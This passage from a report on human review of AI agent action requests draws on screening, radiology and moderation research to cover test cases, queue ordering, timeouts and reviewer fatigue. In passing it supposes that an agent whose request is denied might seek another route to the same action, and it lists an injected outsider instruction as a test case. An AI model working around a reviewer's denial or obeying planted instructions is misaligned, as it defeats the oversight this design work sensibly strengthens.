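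The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets unlike the probes. The researchers had 160 students look for either a T or an O, and varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. The benefit was largest for a letter that appeared in all the probes (0.82 standard deviations), much smaller for one that appeared in 20% of them (0.25), and absent for one that never appeared. Other studies suggest that the probes need not match the targets exactly. Wolfe's bursts worked even though their guns and knives differed from those in the ordinary trials. People also found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but a common water bottle did not help them find a rare gun.

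In the third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 students. One letter appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. The catch rate on ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. When there was no target, students looked at about as many items as before (16.8 against 16.5), but they looked first at items resembling the more common probe. Misses in which they never looked at the target fell from 17.8% of target trials to 12.5%. Misses in which they looked at the target but failed to recognise it did not fall reliably. This suggests that test cases in agent approval would do more for a reviewer who never reads the recipient's address than for one who reads it and wrongly thinks it is fine.

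The last experiment removed the feedback for about half of 81 students. Probes raised the catch rate for the more frequently probed letter from 70.5% to 78.9%, and feedback made no reliable difference to the gain. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly because people come to expect more targets. They still recommend feedback, partly because students who got it were more accurate overall (75.1% against 68.0%). That gap is weak evidence for feedback because it was not reliably larger in the block with probes than in the block without them. The two groups may have differed in skill. A better reason is that people who miss a probe don't learn that a target was there unless they are told. Without feedback, students missed about 30% of the probes, and the catch rate for the less frequently probed letter did not rise.

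### Test cases against a second reader

A company could instead spend the extra time on having two people review each request. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared the two approaches at about the same workload. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe had students do the same with artificial images, 4% of which contained a target. In the other approach, only one student read each image at first, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target. These catch trials raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Chen and Howe told the students about them in advance, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

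The students probably found more targets with catch trials than with a second reader. When the targets were letters that stood out from the background, there was weak evidence that sensitivity (d′) also improved. When the targets were blurred discs meant to resemble tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ stayed about the same. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

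Becker and colleagues saw almost no false alarms because a T is easy to recognize once someone looks at it. Agent actions are often harder to classify, like the blurred discs. For example, a reviewer has to judge whether a deletion goes beyond "clean up the project folder", and a reviewer who expects more trouble will probably deny more harmless deletions too. A password in an outgoing email is easier to recognize, like the T. Test cases should therefore improve detection with the fewest extra false alarms when the harm is obvious to anyone who reads the request.

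### Fictitious threats at airports

Threat image projection is the largest precedent. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once that it was a test. Many countries require it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at many European airports who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may differ in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified.

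Test images that look fake are a known weakness. Riz à Porta and colleagues showed 600 test images to 51 screeners from the airport where the images were used, who judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a bomb at an impossible angle, or a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would leave it. Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had placed the threat inside a bag. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the test threats, and would probably catch a smaller share of real ones. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do well on test images also tend to do well on a separate certification exam.

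### Making test cases for agent approval

The best sources are the company's own past incidents and the ordinary mistakes its agents make. Since the benefit may not spread from one kind of harm to another, the set should cover each kind that the company most wants to catch. A few examples:

| Failure | Test request | What the reviewer should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | Pay for two museum tickets for 14 June | The user asked for 15 June |
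| Too much data | Send report.csv to the outside auditor | The file holds invoice rows, and the user allowed only totals |
| Too wide a scope | Delete 340 files from a shared folder | The user asked to delete drafts, and some of the files are signed contracts |
| Instruction from an outsider | Change a supplier's bank details | The request came from an email attachment, not from the user |

An easy way to make a realistic test case is to copy a harmless request from the previous week and change one detail. The copy keeps the agent's usual wording, along with a believable user instruction and trace. Evans and colleagues made their test cases realistic by giving old mammograms invented names, dates of birth and requisition numbers. Nearly half came with earlier scans for comparison, and no radiologist reported recognising any of the old mammograms. A request with an empty trace, or with "attacker@evil.example"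 as the recipient, is easy to spot as a test. Someone other than the case's writer should confirm that denial is the right answer, because reviewers learn to deny harmless requests from cases with debatable answers.

Test cases should not be too easy either. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious found that the time people take to find targets affects how long they search before giving up (*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, 2022). If reviewers can spot every test case in two seconds, they may learn to stop looking after two seconds.

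Approving a test case must not execute any action. It is safest to have no paused agent waiting on the request, so that the application only records the answer and discards the request. Similarly, "Don't ask again" must not save a standing rule, and a comment typed with a denial must not reach a working agent. Any files that the reviewer can open should contain invented data. The company also has to keep test cases out of its incident reports and customer records, as Evans and colleagues did when they blocked their cases from official reports.

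As soon as the reviewer decides on a test case, the screen should show that it was a test and point out the detail that mattered, whether or not the reviewer caught the problem. If a reviewer denies a request and sees no such message, they know the request was real and may need reporting. Ordinary harmless requests should get no message.

Known test cases suit a team that reviews requests from many agents. They are harder to use when the reviewer is also the user, who will notice a task they never set. Anthropic avoided this problem in its study by replacing the text of a real permission prompt, but its testers had agreed to take part in research. A company that did the same to its customers would be experimenting on them, so it should at least ask them first.

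### How many to add

Suppose the company adds 20 test cases to the day's 1,000 requests. Reviewers then see 38 requests that they should deny out of 1,020, so the apparent prevalence roughly doubles, from 1.8% to 3.7%. At 40 seconds each, the test cases take about 13 minutes to review. The experiments used far more:

| Test cases per 1,000 requests | Apparent prevalence | Extra review time | Comparison |
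|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | none | Filtered queue |
| 20 | 3.7% | 13 minutes | Starting rate |
| 200 | 18% | 2 hours 13 minutes | One probe per five ordinary trials, as in the first probe experiment |
| 754 | 44% | 8 hours 23 minutes | Prevalence in Chen and Howe's experiments |

Twenty cases may be too few to change how people review. The hospital's test cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, but the radiologists still missed 30% of the test cases, although they were told a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. The company can, however, concentrate its test cases on a few kinds of harmful request. If the 18 harmful requests fall evenly into nine kinds, each kind makes up 0.2% of the queue. Spreading 20 test cases over all nine raises each kind to only about 0.4%. Using ten for each of the two most damaging kinds would raise both to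 about 1.2%, above the level at which Airport Scanner players found most items, though a level taken from a game is only a rough guide. Reviewers would probably not get better at catching the other seven kinds, but an occasional test of each would show whether they were catching them.

Even at the low rate, the test cases measure how well reviewers catch errors. With two reviewers, each sees ten test cases a day and 200 in a month of 20 working days, which is enough to estimate each reviewer's catch rate to within about six percentage points. A single day's result means little, because a reviewer who catches 70% on average will catch four or fewer out of ten about one day in twenty. Companies can also use the test cases to compare two versions of an approval screen.

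If the only aim is to identify the better reviewers, a short session with many harmful requests may be enough. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found a correlation of 0.67 between scores at 50% prevalence and scores at 10%. But such a session would overstate how much those reviewers catch in the real queue, as the hospital study shows.

### What the tests cost

Writing the cases may take longer than reviewing them. If no reviewer should see the same case twice, the two reviewers need ten new cases a day between them. If each one takes ten minutes to write and check, that adds up to 100 minutes a day, more than seven times the review time. A language model could draft variants, but a person would still have to check them.

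Known test cases can also increase false denials. Suppose the tests work only by making reviewers readier to deny, and raise the catch rate from 70% to 78%, the level needed to make up for what the filter lets through. With d′ unchanged at 2.17, the false denial rate rises from 5% to about 8%. Reviewers then catch 1.4 more harmful actions a day and wrongly deny about 31 more harmless ones, or about 21 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if the harmful action is leaking a customer database, but not if it is misnaming a file. If the tests also improve discriminability, each extra catch brings fewer false denials.

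Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests instead of the harm. The company can check for this by comparing their catch rates on new test cases and older ones. If they do much better on the older cases, they have probably learned them from experience or from each other, and the company should retire those cases. Test cases should appear among routine requests as well as suspicious ones. For baggage screening, Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend placing more test threats inside bags, where they look realistic, but keeping some in the trays so that screeners don't stop checking trays.

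Some reviewers may resent being tested. The experience of the airport screeners who found their work more engaging suggests that this is avoidable, but unrealistic tests, or a penalty after one bad day, would make resentment more likely. It seems wise to tell reviewers about the tests and how their scores will be used, but not which requests are tests. Telling them may not stop the tests from working, since Chen and Howe's students knew about the catch trials and still changed how they searched.

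The largest uncertainty is whether approving agent actions resembles visual search. Caruso and colleagues describe a contrary finding from tasks in which people classify items one at a time. Without feedback, people often widen a category as its members become rarer, so they start to see threats in faces they would earlier have called neutral. Reviewers who get no feedback might likewise become stricter as harmful actions grow rarer, and adding test cases could then make them more lenient. Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands, showed no sign of such strictness. A company can find out whether test cases make its own reviewers stricter or more lenient by introducing them to half the reviewers first and comparing how often the two groups deny ordinary requests.

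## Ordering the queue and assigning reviewers

The two reviewers in the running example together need 11 hours to read the 1,000 requests that the filter forwards each day. Requests arrive in bursts, so some have to wait, which may hold up an agent and the people who need its work. A designer can choose which requests wait longest and who reads them. The order may also affect what reviewers notice, which is a separate problem from delay. The best evidence on delay comes from radiology, where a scan showing a dangerous condition can sit unopened for hours behind routine ones.

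### A simulated X-ray queue

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated the X-ray queue at Hamburg's university hospital. They took arrival and reporting times from 1,408 real examinations and used 600 X-rays to estimate how common eight findings were. A simulated machine produced about a million X-rays over 11,000 simulated days, and a simulated radiologist reported on them at the real department's pace. In one run, the radiologist read the X-rays in order of arrival. In the others, an AI system looked for the eight findings and ordered the queue by their urgency. The most urgent finding was a collapsed lung, which appeared in 3.8% of the X-rays.

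The table gives the time to a finished report, in minutes:

| Rule | Collapsed lung, mean | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, mean | Normal X-ray, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| AI priority | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI priority, set to miss fewer findings | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| AI priority with a waiting limit | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
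| Priority from an AI that makes no mistakes | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

Using AI to prioritize X-rays more than halved the average wait for those showing a collapsed lung, but the longest wait rose from about 15 hours to nearly 20. The AI missed 18% of collapsed lungs. Unless it found something else in the same X-ray, a missed case went to the back of the queue with the normal ones, and every urgent X-ray that arrived later was placed ahead of it.

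Making the AI more sensitive did not solve the problem. When Baltruschat and colleagues set it to miss only 5% of collapsed lungs, its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 20% and the longest wait grew slightly, probably because the extra false alarms kept the remaining missed cases waiting longer. A million X-rays include about 38,000 collapsed lungs, so a 5% miss rate still leaves about 1,900 at the back of the queue, and just one of them can set the longest wait. For the same reason, a company should track the share of requests that wait more than, say, an hour, as well as the longest wait.

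A waiting limit worked better. Any X-ray that had waited longer than a set time moved to the front, whatever the AI had found. This added about three minutes to the average wait for a collapsed lung and cut the longest wait by more than three hours, though the longest was still above the 890 minutes under first in, first out. An overdue case at the front still has to wait until a radiologist is free, and other overdue cases may need the same radiologist.

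If every X-ray takes equally long to read, reordering the queue leaves the total waiting time unchanged, so each minute saved on an urgent case is added to the wait for other cases. Here, the average wait for normal X-rays rose by 34 minutes. That seems worthwhile in a hospital, where a patient with healthy lungs loses little by waiting.

### Results from working hospitals

In 2025, Momin and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of AI triage. They found that systems that reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while those that only displayed a notification cut it by 7.6% (reported in Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*). A radiologist has to notice a notification, stop and find the scan, whereas a reordered list makes the urgent scan the next one to open. The two kinds of system ran in different hospitals and on different kinds of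 scan, so these extra steps may not explain the whole gap.

Reordering a queue can only help when items are waiting. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) reports that after a hospital introduced AI triage, the mean turnaround for scans showing a blood clot in the lungs fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. Outside working hours it went from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance. In a similar study described by Imaging Technology News (2023), the wait for such scans fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes, while the reading time stayed at about 26. During regular hours, waits became shorter only for scans ordered as routine, presumably because those marked urgent were already near the front.

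In preliminary results, one large trial, ACCEPT-AI, found no benefit from using AI to prioritize head scans in three British emergency departments. *Research Presentation Session*, a set of abstracts from the European Society of Radiology's congress, reports that the median turnaround for scans with urgent findings was 34 minutes before the change and 35 minutes after. Half of these reports were already ready in about half an hour, so there may have been little delay left to remove.

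By contrast, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* that mean turnaround fell from 876 to 82 minutes. Eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and, after a break of at least four weeks, read them again in an order set by AI. But in the second round software also drafted their reports, and the median time spent on each X-ray fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. Turnaround for normal X-rays, which reordering alone would have delayed, fell from 826 to 88 minutes, so most of the gain must have come from something other than the order. The order did help the 28 critical X-rays, whose turnaround was 19% shorter than average in the first round and 49% shorter in the second. Turnaround was measured from the start of the radiologist's reporting session, so these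 figures are not patients' actual waits.

For agent approvals, these results suggest that putting an urgent request next in line works better than adding a badge or sending an alert. They also suggest that a company whose reviewers usually answer within a minute or two would gain little from a clever ordering rule.

### What happens while an item waits

Hospitals read the scans of dangerous cases first because those patients may get worse while they wait. A harmful agent action does no harm while it is paused for review, but the wait holds up harmless requests. Putting dangerous requests first would therefore often speed up the wrong ones. Social media companies face both situations because some posts stay visible until a moderator reviews them, while others stay hidden.

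*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook, now Meta, orders posts that users have reported or classifiers have flagged. The company estimates how many bad experiences a review would prevent for the effort it takes, based on how severe the suspected violation is, how many people will probably see the post, and how long a reviewer will need. A post with 1,000 expected views that takes half a minute to judge could come ahead of an equally severe video with 10,000 expected views that takes ten minutes. Predicted views change as a post spreads, so the system can reorder the queue while posts wait.

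For reports that need a quick answer, Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula that also counts the time already spent waiting:

priority = probability of escalation + α × commit(time waited)

A classifier estimates the probability that the report will escalate, the commit function grows with time in the queue, and α sets how much waiting counts. In simulations, raising α made the reports most likely to escalate wait longer, but fewer reports missed their deadline. The commit function is a gradual version of the Hamburg waiting limit because it moves an old item steadily up the queue instead of straight to the front.

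QUEST is a simulator that replays past posts with the reviewers' real schedules and skills and shows what would have happened under a different rule. Facebook used it to plan staffing, decide which automatic decisions people should check, and choose the order of review within and between queues. An ordinary experiment on half the queues would have been hard to interpret because the same reviewers serve several queues, so a change in one affects the others.

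In one simulation, Makhijani and colleagues compared two ways of sharing reviewers among three groups of queues. Under strict ranking, reviewers took everything from the top group first. Under the alternative, they drew from the lowest-value group 40% of the time. Strict ranking gave the top group faster answers and prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, but the 40% share did better when there were more reviewers. Strict ranking can also leave a low-priority queue with no reviewers when everyone qualified to work on it is busy elsewhere.

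Reddit's volunteer moderators mostly choose their own review order, and they do it in different ways. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 of them, 106 of whom used the site's moderation queue. Just over half of those 106 worked straight through the list at least some of the time. Some took the oldest items first because that seemed fairer, and others took the newest first because people were still arguing there. Some started with user complaints, and others with posts that the automatic filter had hidden, so that innocent authors would not wait long. One moderator looked first at public posts that had comments, then at the hidden ones.

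That last approach comes closest to what an agent queue needs. If an action has already run but is still reversible, reviewers should see the riskiest actions first, because the harm may be growing. If the action is on hold, they should first see the requests that are costly to delay. Makhijani and colleagues mention Smith's rule, which ranks jobs by benefit per unit of time. For held requests, that means dividing the cost per minute of delay by the review time in minutes. Suppose a refund costs $2 for each minute a customer waits and takes 40 seconds to review, while a software release costs $3 a minute and takes two minutes. The refund scores 3 and the release 1.5. Reviewing the refund first costs $9.33 in delay, compared with $11.33 if the release goes first.

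One exception is a day when reviewers can't finish the queue. If unread requests will run anyway, or tired reviewers will rush the last hundred, the riskiest requests should come first even though they are on hold. Reviewers can also infer from a queue sorted by risk that the top request is suspicious, even if the screen doesn't show the score.

### How load turns into delay

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary at random around an average. If the reviewer can handle μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is

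time in system = 1 / (μ − λ)

At 40 seconds each, a reviewer handles 90 requests an hour:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50% | 1 minute 20 seconds | 1 |
| 80 | 89% | 6 minutes | 8 |
| 88 | 98% | 30 minutes | 44 |
| 89 | 99% | 1 hour | 89 |
| 90 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

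Increasing arrivals from 80 to 88 an hour adds 10% to the work but multiplies the delay by five. Random bursts create a backlog that the reviewer can clear only with spare capacity, and the increase cuts that capacity from ten requests an hour to two.

Real queues behave in much the same way, even though arrivals and staffing change through the day. In a QUEST simulation, Makhijani and colleagues moved one queue to a team in Texas, which raised the team's work from 1,601 to 1,653 hours. The team had 1,660 reviewer hours available, so its reviewers went from 96.4% busy to 99.6%. This 3% increase in work made average turnaround about seven times as long, up from 189 seconds to 1,343.

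If the company in the running example gets its 1,000 requests evenly over an eight-hour day, 125 arrive each hour and its two reviewers can handle 180. With a shared queue, the two-reviewer version of the formula gives an average time of 77 seconds per request, including the 40 seconds of review. If one reviewer is ill, the other falls behind by 35 requests an hour and ends the day with 280 unread, whatever order the queue is in. The company also shouldn't staff so tightly that its reviewers are always busy, because idle time keeps waits short. Reviewers who can see a long backlog may also start to skim.

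### Forwarding fewer requests when the queue is long

Changing what enters the queue can also control the backlog. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds for predicted harm. The software removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps posts below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers. Because the thresholds don't change with the workload, reviewers get more posts than they can handle on busy days and sit idle on quiet days while the software makes mistakes they could have corrected.

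Fixed thresholds also don't account for a prediction's uncertainty. Two posts can have the same expected harm even though posts like the first are all mildly harmful, while most posts like the second are harmless and a few are very harmful. A human reviewer can improve the decision about the second post much more.

Lykouris and Weng propose that the software forward a post for human review only if the expected loss from deciding alone, suitably weighted, is larger than the delay that one more review would cause. The expected loss is the smaller of the loss from keeping the post and the loss from removing it. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. As that number grows, a post needs a higher expected loss to enter the queue.

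Suppose a company charges each new request in an agent queue 25 cents for every request already waiting. An agent tries to delete a file, which has a 1% chance of doing $500 of damage, and blocking a harmless action costs $8 in lost work. Allowing the deletion has an expected loss of $5 and blocking it about $8, so the filter would allow it if no reviewer were available. It should send the deletion to a reviewer when fewer than 20 requests are waiting, because the charge is then below $5, and otherwise allow it. For a payment with a 1% chance of losing $1,200, allowing it has an expected loss of $12, so blocking it is cheaper. The filter should send the payment to a reviewer when fewer than 32 requests are waiting and otherwise block it.

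Those limits are too high because they come from a model in which reviewers always judge correctly. With a 70% catch rate and a 5% false denial rate, review removes only about $3.10 of the expected loss from the deletion and $3.90 from the payment. The limits fall to about 12 waiting requests for the deletion and 15 for the payment.

Lykouris and Weng prove that as posts stay in circulation longer, the losses from their rule grow much more slowly than those from using only software or only people. In simulations, their rule also did substantially better than rules that disregard the queue. Any filter that learns from its reviewers' decisions gets no feedback on items it never forwards, so it can keep making the same mistake. To address this, the learning version of their rule sometimes forwards a post mainly to learn from the reviewer's decision, and keeps at most one such post waiting at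 a time.

When the queue is long, the high-stakes, irreversible actions that the sorting rule reserves for a person should wait or fail rather than be approved automatically. Otherwise an attacker could flood the queue with trivial requests and then get a dangerous one through unread.

### When nobody answers

A company can stop waiting for an answer about an agent's action, whereas a hospital has to read every X-ray eventually. It makes sense to set two time limits on each request. At the first, perhaps 15 minutes, the request moves to the front of the queue and a backup reviewer gets an alert. At the second, perhaps four hours, the application ends the wait. If most requests reach the first limit, they all move to the front and the queue is back to order of arrival. The company then needs more reviewers or fewer requests.

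Allowing the action at the second limit is a poor default. If 10% of the forwarded requests expired and harmful ones were no more likely to expire than others, 1.8 of the 18 harmful requests would run without review each day, and the reviewers would catch 11.3 instead of 12.6. The real loss could be larger, because reviewers tend to put off difficult requests. Some Reddit moderators admitted to leaving items they were unsure about for somebody else.

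Denial is safer for an action that stands alone, such as sending a newsletter. The application should tell the agent that nobody reviewed the request. Otherwise, the agent may assume that a person refused it and abandon a legitimate task, or it may look for another way to do the same thing.

Denial can also do damage when the agent is partway through a job. For example, it may have cancelled one flight and be waiting for permission to book the replacement. In that case a safe pause is better, where the agent leaves things in a stable condition and the application keeps its saved state until somebody answers. The application should recheck the details before acting on a late approval. If a job has no safe stopping point, the agent should ask for approval of the whole sequence before starting.

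| Request | At the first limit | If there is still no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Send a newsletter | Move to the front | Deny, and report that nobody reviewed it |
| Pay an invoice due today | Alert a second person who can authorise payments | Keep on hold, and tell whoever set the task |
| Book a replacement flight | Alert the traveller | Keep on hold, and reserve the seat if the airline allows it |
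| Finish a database upgrade | Alert the administrator on call | Restore the last working version, then pause |

The company should approve the last of these fallbacks before the upgrade begins, since restoring a database is itself a risky action.

### Who should review what

Facebook's system gives reviewers only the posts they have the skills to judge, and moves a post to another queue if, for example, nobody on the first team reads its language. Makhijani and colleagues also hoped to send each post to the reviewer with the best record on that kind of content, but they note that the best reviewer may not be free.

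Dividing requests between reviewers by type makes people wait longer. Suppose the company's two reviewers stop sharing a queue, and one takes 75 payment requests an hour while the other takes 50 file requests. By the single-reviewer formula, payments take four minutes on average and files take 90 seconds. The overall average is three minutes, compared with 77 seconds for the shared queue, because one reviewer can be idle while the other has a backlog. Letting each reviewer help with the other's queue when their own is empty would reduce the difference, provided both can judge the easier requests.

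It is worth waiting for a specialist when a decision depends on something other reviewers don't know. A database administrator can tell whether a deletion will break another system, but may not know whether the user wanted it. The user knows what they asked for but may not understand the command. A company can send questions about intent to whoever set the task and questions about technical effects to a specialist. A high-stakes action that raises both questions may need both people to review it.

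Reviewers who share a queue can duplicate each other's work. About three quarters of the Reddit moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey had at some point worked on the same item as a colleague at the same time. Some found out only when they tried to ban a user whom somebody else had already banned. Reddit shows who else is active, but one moderator called the signals too subtle and unreliable to use, and others avoided collisions by starting from opposite ends of the list. An approval queue can prevent duplicate work by reserving a request for the person who opens it and releasing it if they do nothing for a few minutes. Reviewers also need a button that passes a hard request to a named colleague, so that it doesn't sit in the queue while everybody skips it.

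### Two readers for the riskiest items

The best evidence for giving risky items more review comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. For half of the roughly 106,000 women in the trial, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one.

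Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion* that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 5.0 without it, while the number of readings fell by 44.2%. That fall implies that roughly 12% of the mammograms had two readers. Finding more cancers at screening doesn't show that the programme missed fewer dangerous ones, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment.

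Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it was no more than 20% worse, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just within that limit. The trial therefore shows that the change did not make screening much worse on this measure, but the apparent 12% improvement could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI system and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 1.5% of women without cancer got a false alarm.

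The trial changed the number of readers, but as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the mammograms, which may account for much of the gain in detection. The gain is less clear when other trials are included. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined MASAI with two other prospective trials and found a detection rate 1.13 times that of standard reading, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55. A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports giving low-risk items one reader, but not letting them through unread.

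Having two people review all 1,000 forwarded requests would take a company 22 hours of reviewer time a day. Having a second reviewer only for the riskiest 100 would cut that to about 12 hours, a saving close to the one in the trial. The running example has one reviewer per request, so adding a second for those 100 would take another 67 minutes. Suppose those 100 include nine of the 18 harmful requests, and either reviewer's denial stops the action. The first reviewer misses 2.7 of the nine. If the second catches 70% of those, the company stops about 1.9 more harmful actions a day and wrongly denies about four more harmless ones.

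The real gain would probably be smaller, because two reviewers are likely to wrongly approve the same requests, just as Anthropic's testers and filter tended to miss the same commands. A second reviewer with different expertise may make fewer of the same mistakes as the first. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's answer.

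## Setting batch size, session length and breaks

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are as good at the end of the day as at the start. If they get worse as they go on, a company should limit how much they review at once. Advice about "batch size" can refer to any of three limits, which address different problems. One is how many requests a person reviews in one sitting, since reviewers may tire. Another is how large a single item, such as a code change, can be, since reviewers may lose track of a long one. The third is how many actions one click can allow, since reviewers may allow an action in a group without having looked at it.

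### Long sittings

In the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines 30 to 45 minutes into a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. They also missed more of these jumps after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts for such work. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement and have found it in many laboratory tasks. Regulators have responded with limits such as the European rules that restrict airport screeners to 20 or 30 minutes of continuous viewing.

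Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, and test whether the decrement appears in real mammogram reading. They analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England, which 360 specialists had read at their own pace, taking breaks when they chose. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and doctors diagnosed another 2,046 within three years. For each decision, the researchers counted how many women's mammograms the specialist had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes. They tracked this count up to 200, which takes most specialists over two hours to reach.

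The share of cancers that readers detected did not reliably change. The recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, fell from 4.66% at the start of a sitting to 3.99% at the 40th woman, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. Most recalls are false alarms, so readers were sparing healthy women a worrying appointment. Mean reading time also fell, from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds per woman.

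A modest drop in cancer detection is still possible. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to about 8% fewer cancers detected, with an interval from 21% fewer to 3% more.

Two checks make it unlikely that the fall in recalls came from differences between early and late cases or between readers. For about half the women, the two readers went through the list in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer as they went. Recalls also fell within sittings of every length, so the fall isn't just due to quick, lenient readers choosing to work longer.

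Breaks partly reversed the change. After at least eight hours away, readers began by recalling about 5% of women. The starting rate was 4.7% when the analysis included breaks as short as 20 minutes. A break therefore seems to make readers more likely to recall women, though it may not make them better at spotting cancer.

### A rising threshold

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers' decision threshold rose while their ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms stayed about the same. After a run of normal mammograms, readers wanted stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman, and they stopped searching sooner, much as people do when targets are rare. A higher threshold usually means readers catch fewer cancers, but if they start out recalling women with only the faintest signs, they can drop those recalls and miss hardly any additional cancers.

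A Norwegian analysis did find a small loss. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, covered 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The table gives their adjusted estimates, with d′ and c calculated by the formulas given earlier:

| Position in the sitting | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
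| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Discriminability barely changes as the threshold rises, which fits the explanation proposed for England. Between the 10th and 200th positions, the number of cancers flagged fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings, or about 10%. That is close to the uncertain 8% in the English data, so the two studies may not disagree. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that any disagreement could arise because the Norwegian radiologists started from a point where raising the threshold causes more cancers to be missed. The Norwegian radiologists also read faster, and Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounts for 17% of the decline in flagged cancers.

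The Norwegian figures have two weaknesses. Staff sometimes alerted radiologists to suspicious mammograms, and the radiologists read those first, which left fewer cancers for later in the sitting. The estimates exclude the first three positions, but that may not remove the whole effect. The study also counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so it leaves out cancers that both radiologists missed.

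If readers became less accurate towards the end of a list, two readers working in opposite orders should each catch some of what the other missed. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested this in the randomised trial that supplied the English data (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016). Among 1,194,147 women, screening found cancer in 0.88% when the second reader reversed the order and 0.87% when both readers used the same order. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes a gain that large.

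The typical list had only 35 women and took less than half an hour, which may be too short for performance to decline. Readers did not follow the trial's instructions in 13% of cases in the reversed group. In most hospitals the second reader could also see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it.

Sittings can also be too short. Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading*, analysed 121,652 examinations by breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays. The 15 radiologists' false alarm rate dropped from 15.5% on the first examination of a sitting to 10.5% after three, with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught. Adjusting for differences between patients and times of day shrank the drop to about two points, from 11.5% to 9.4%. Radiologists apparently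 need a few cases to warm up, and interrupting them every few minutes would make them warm up again each time.

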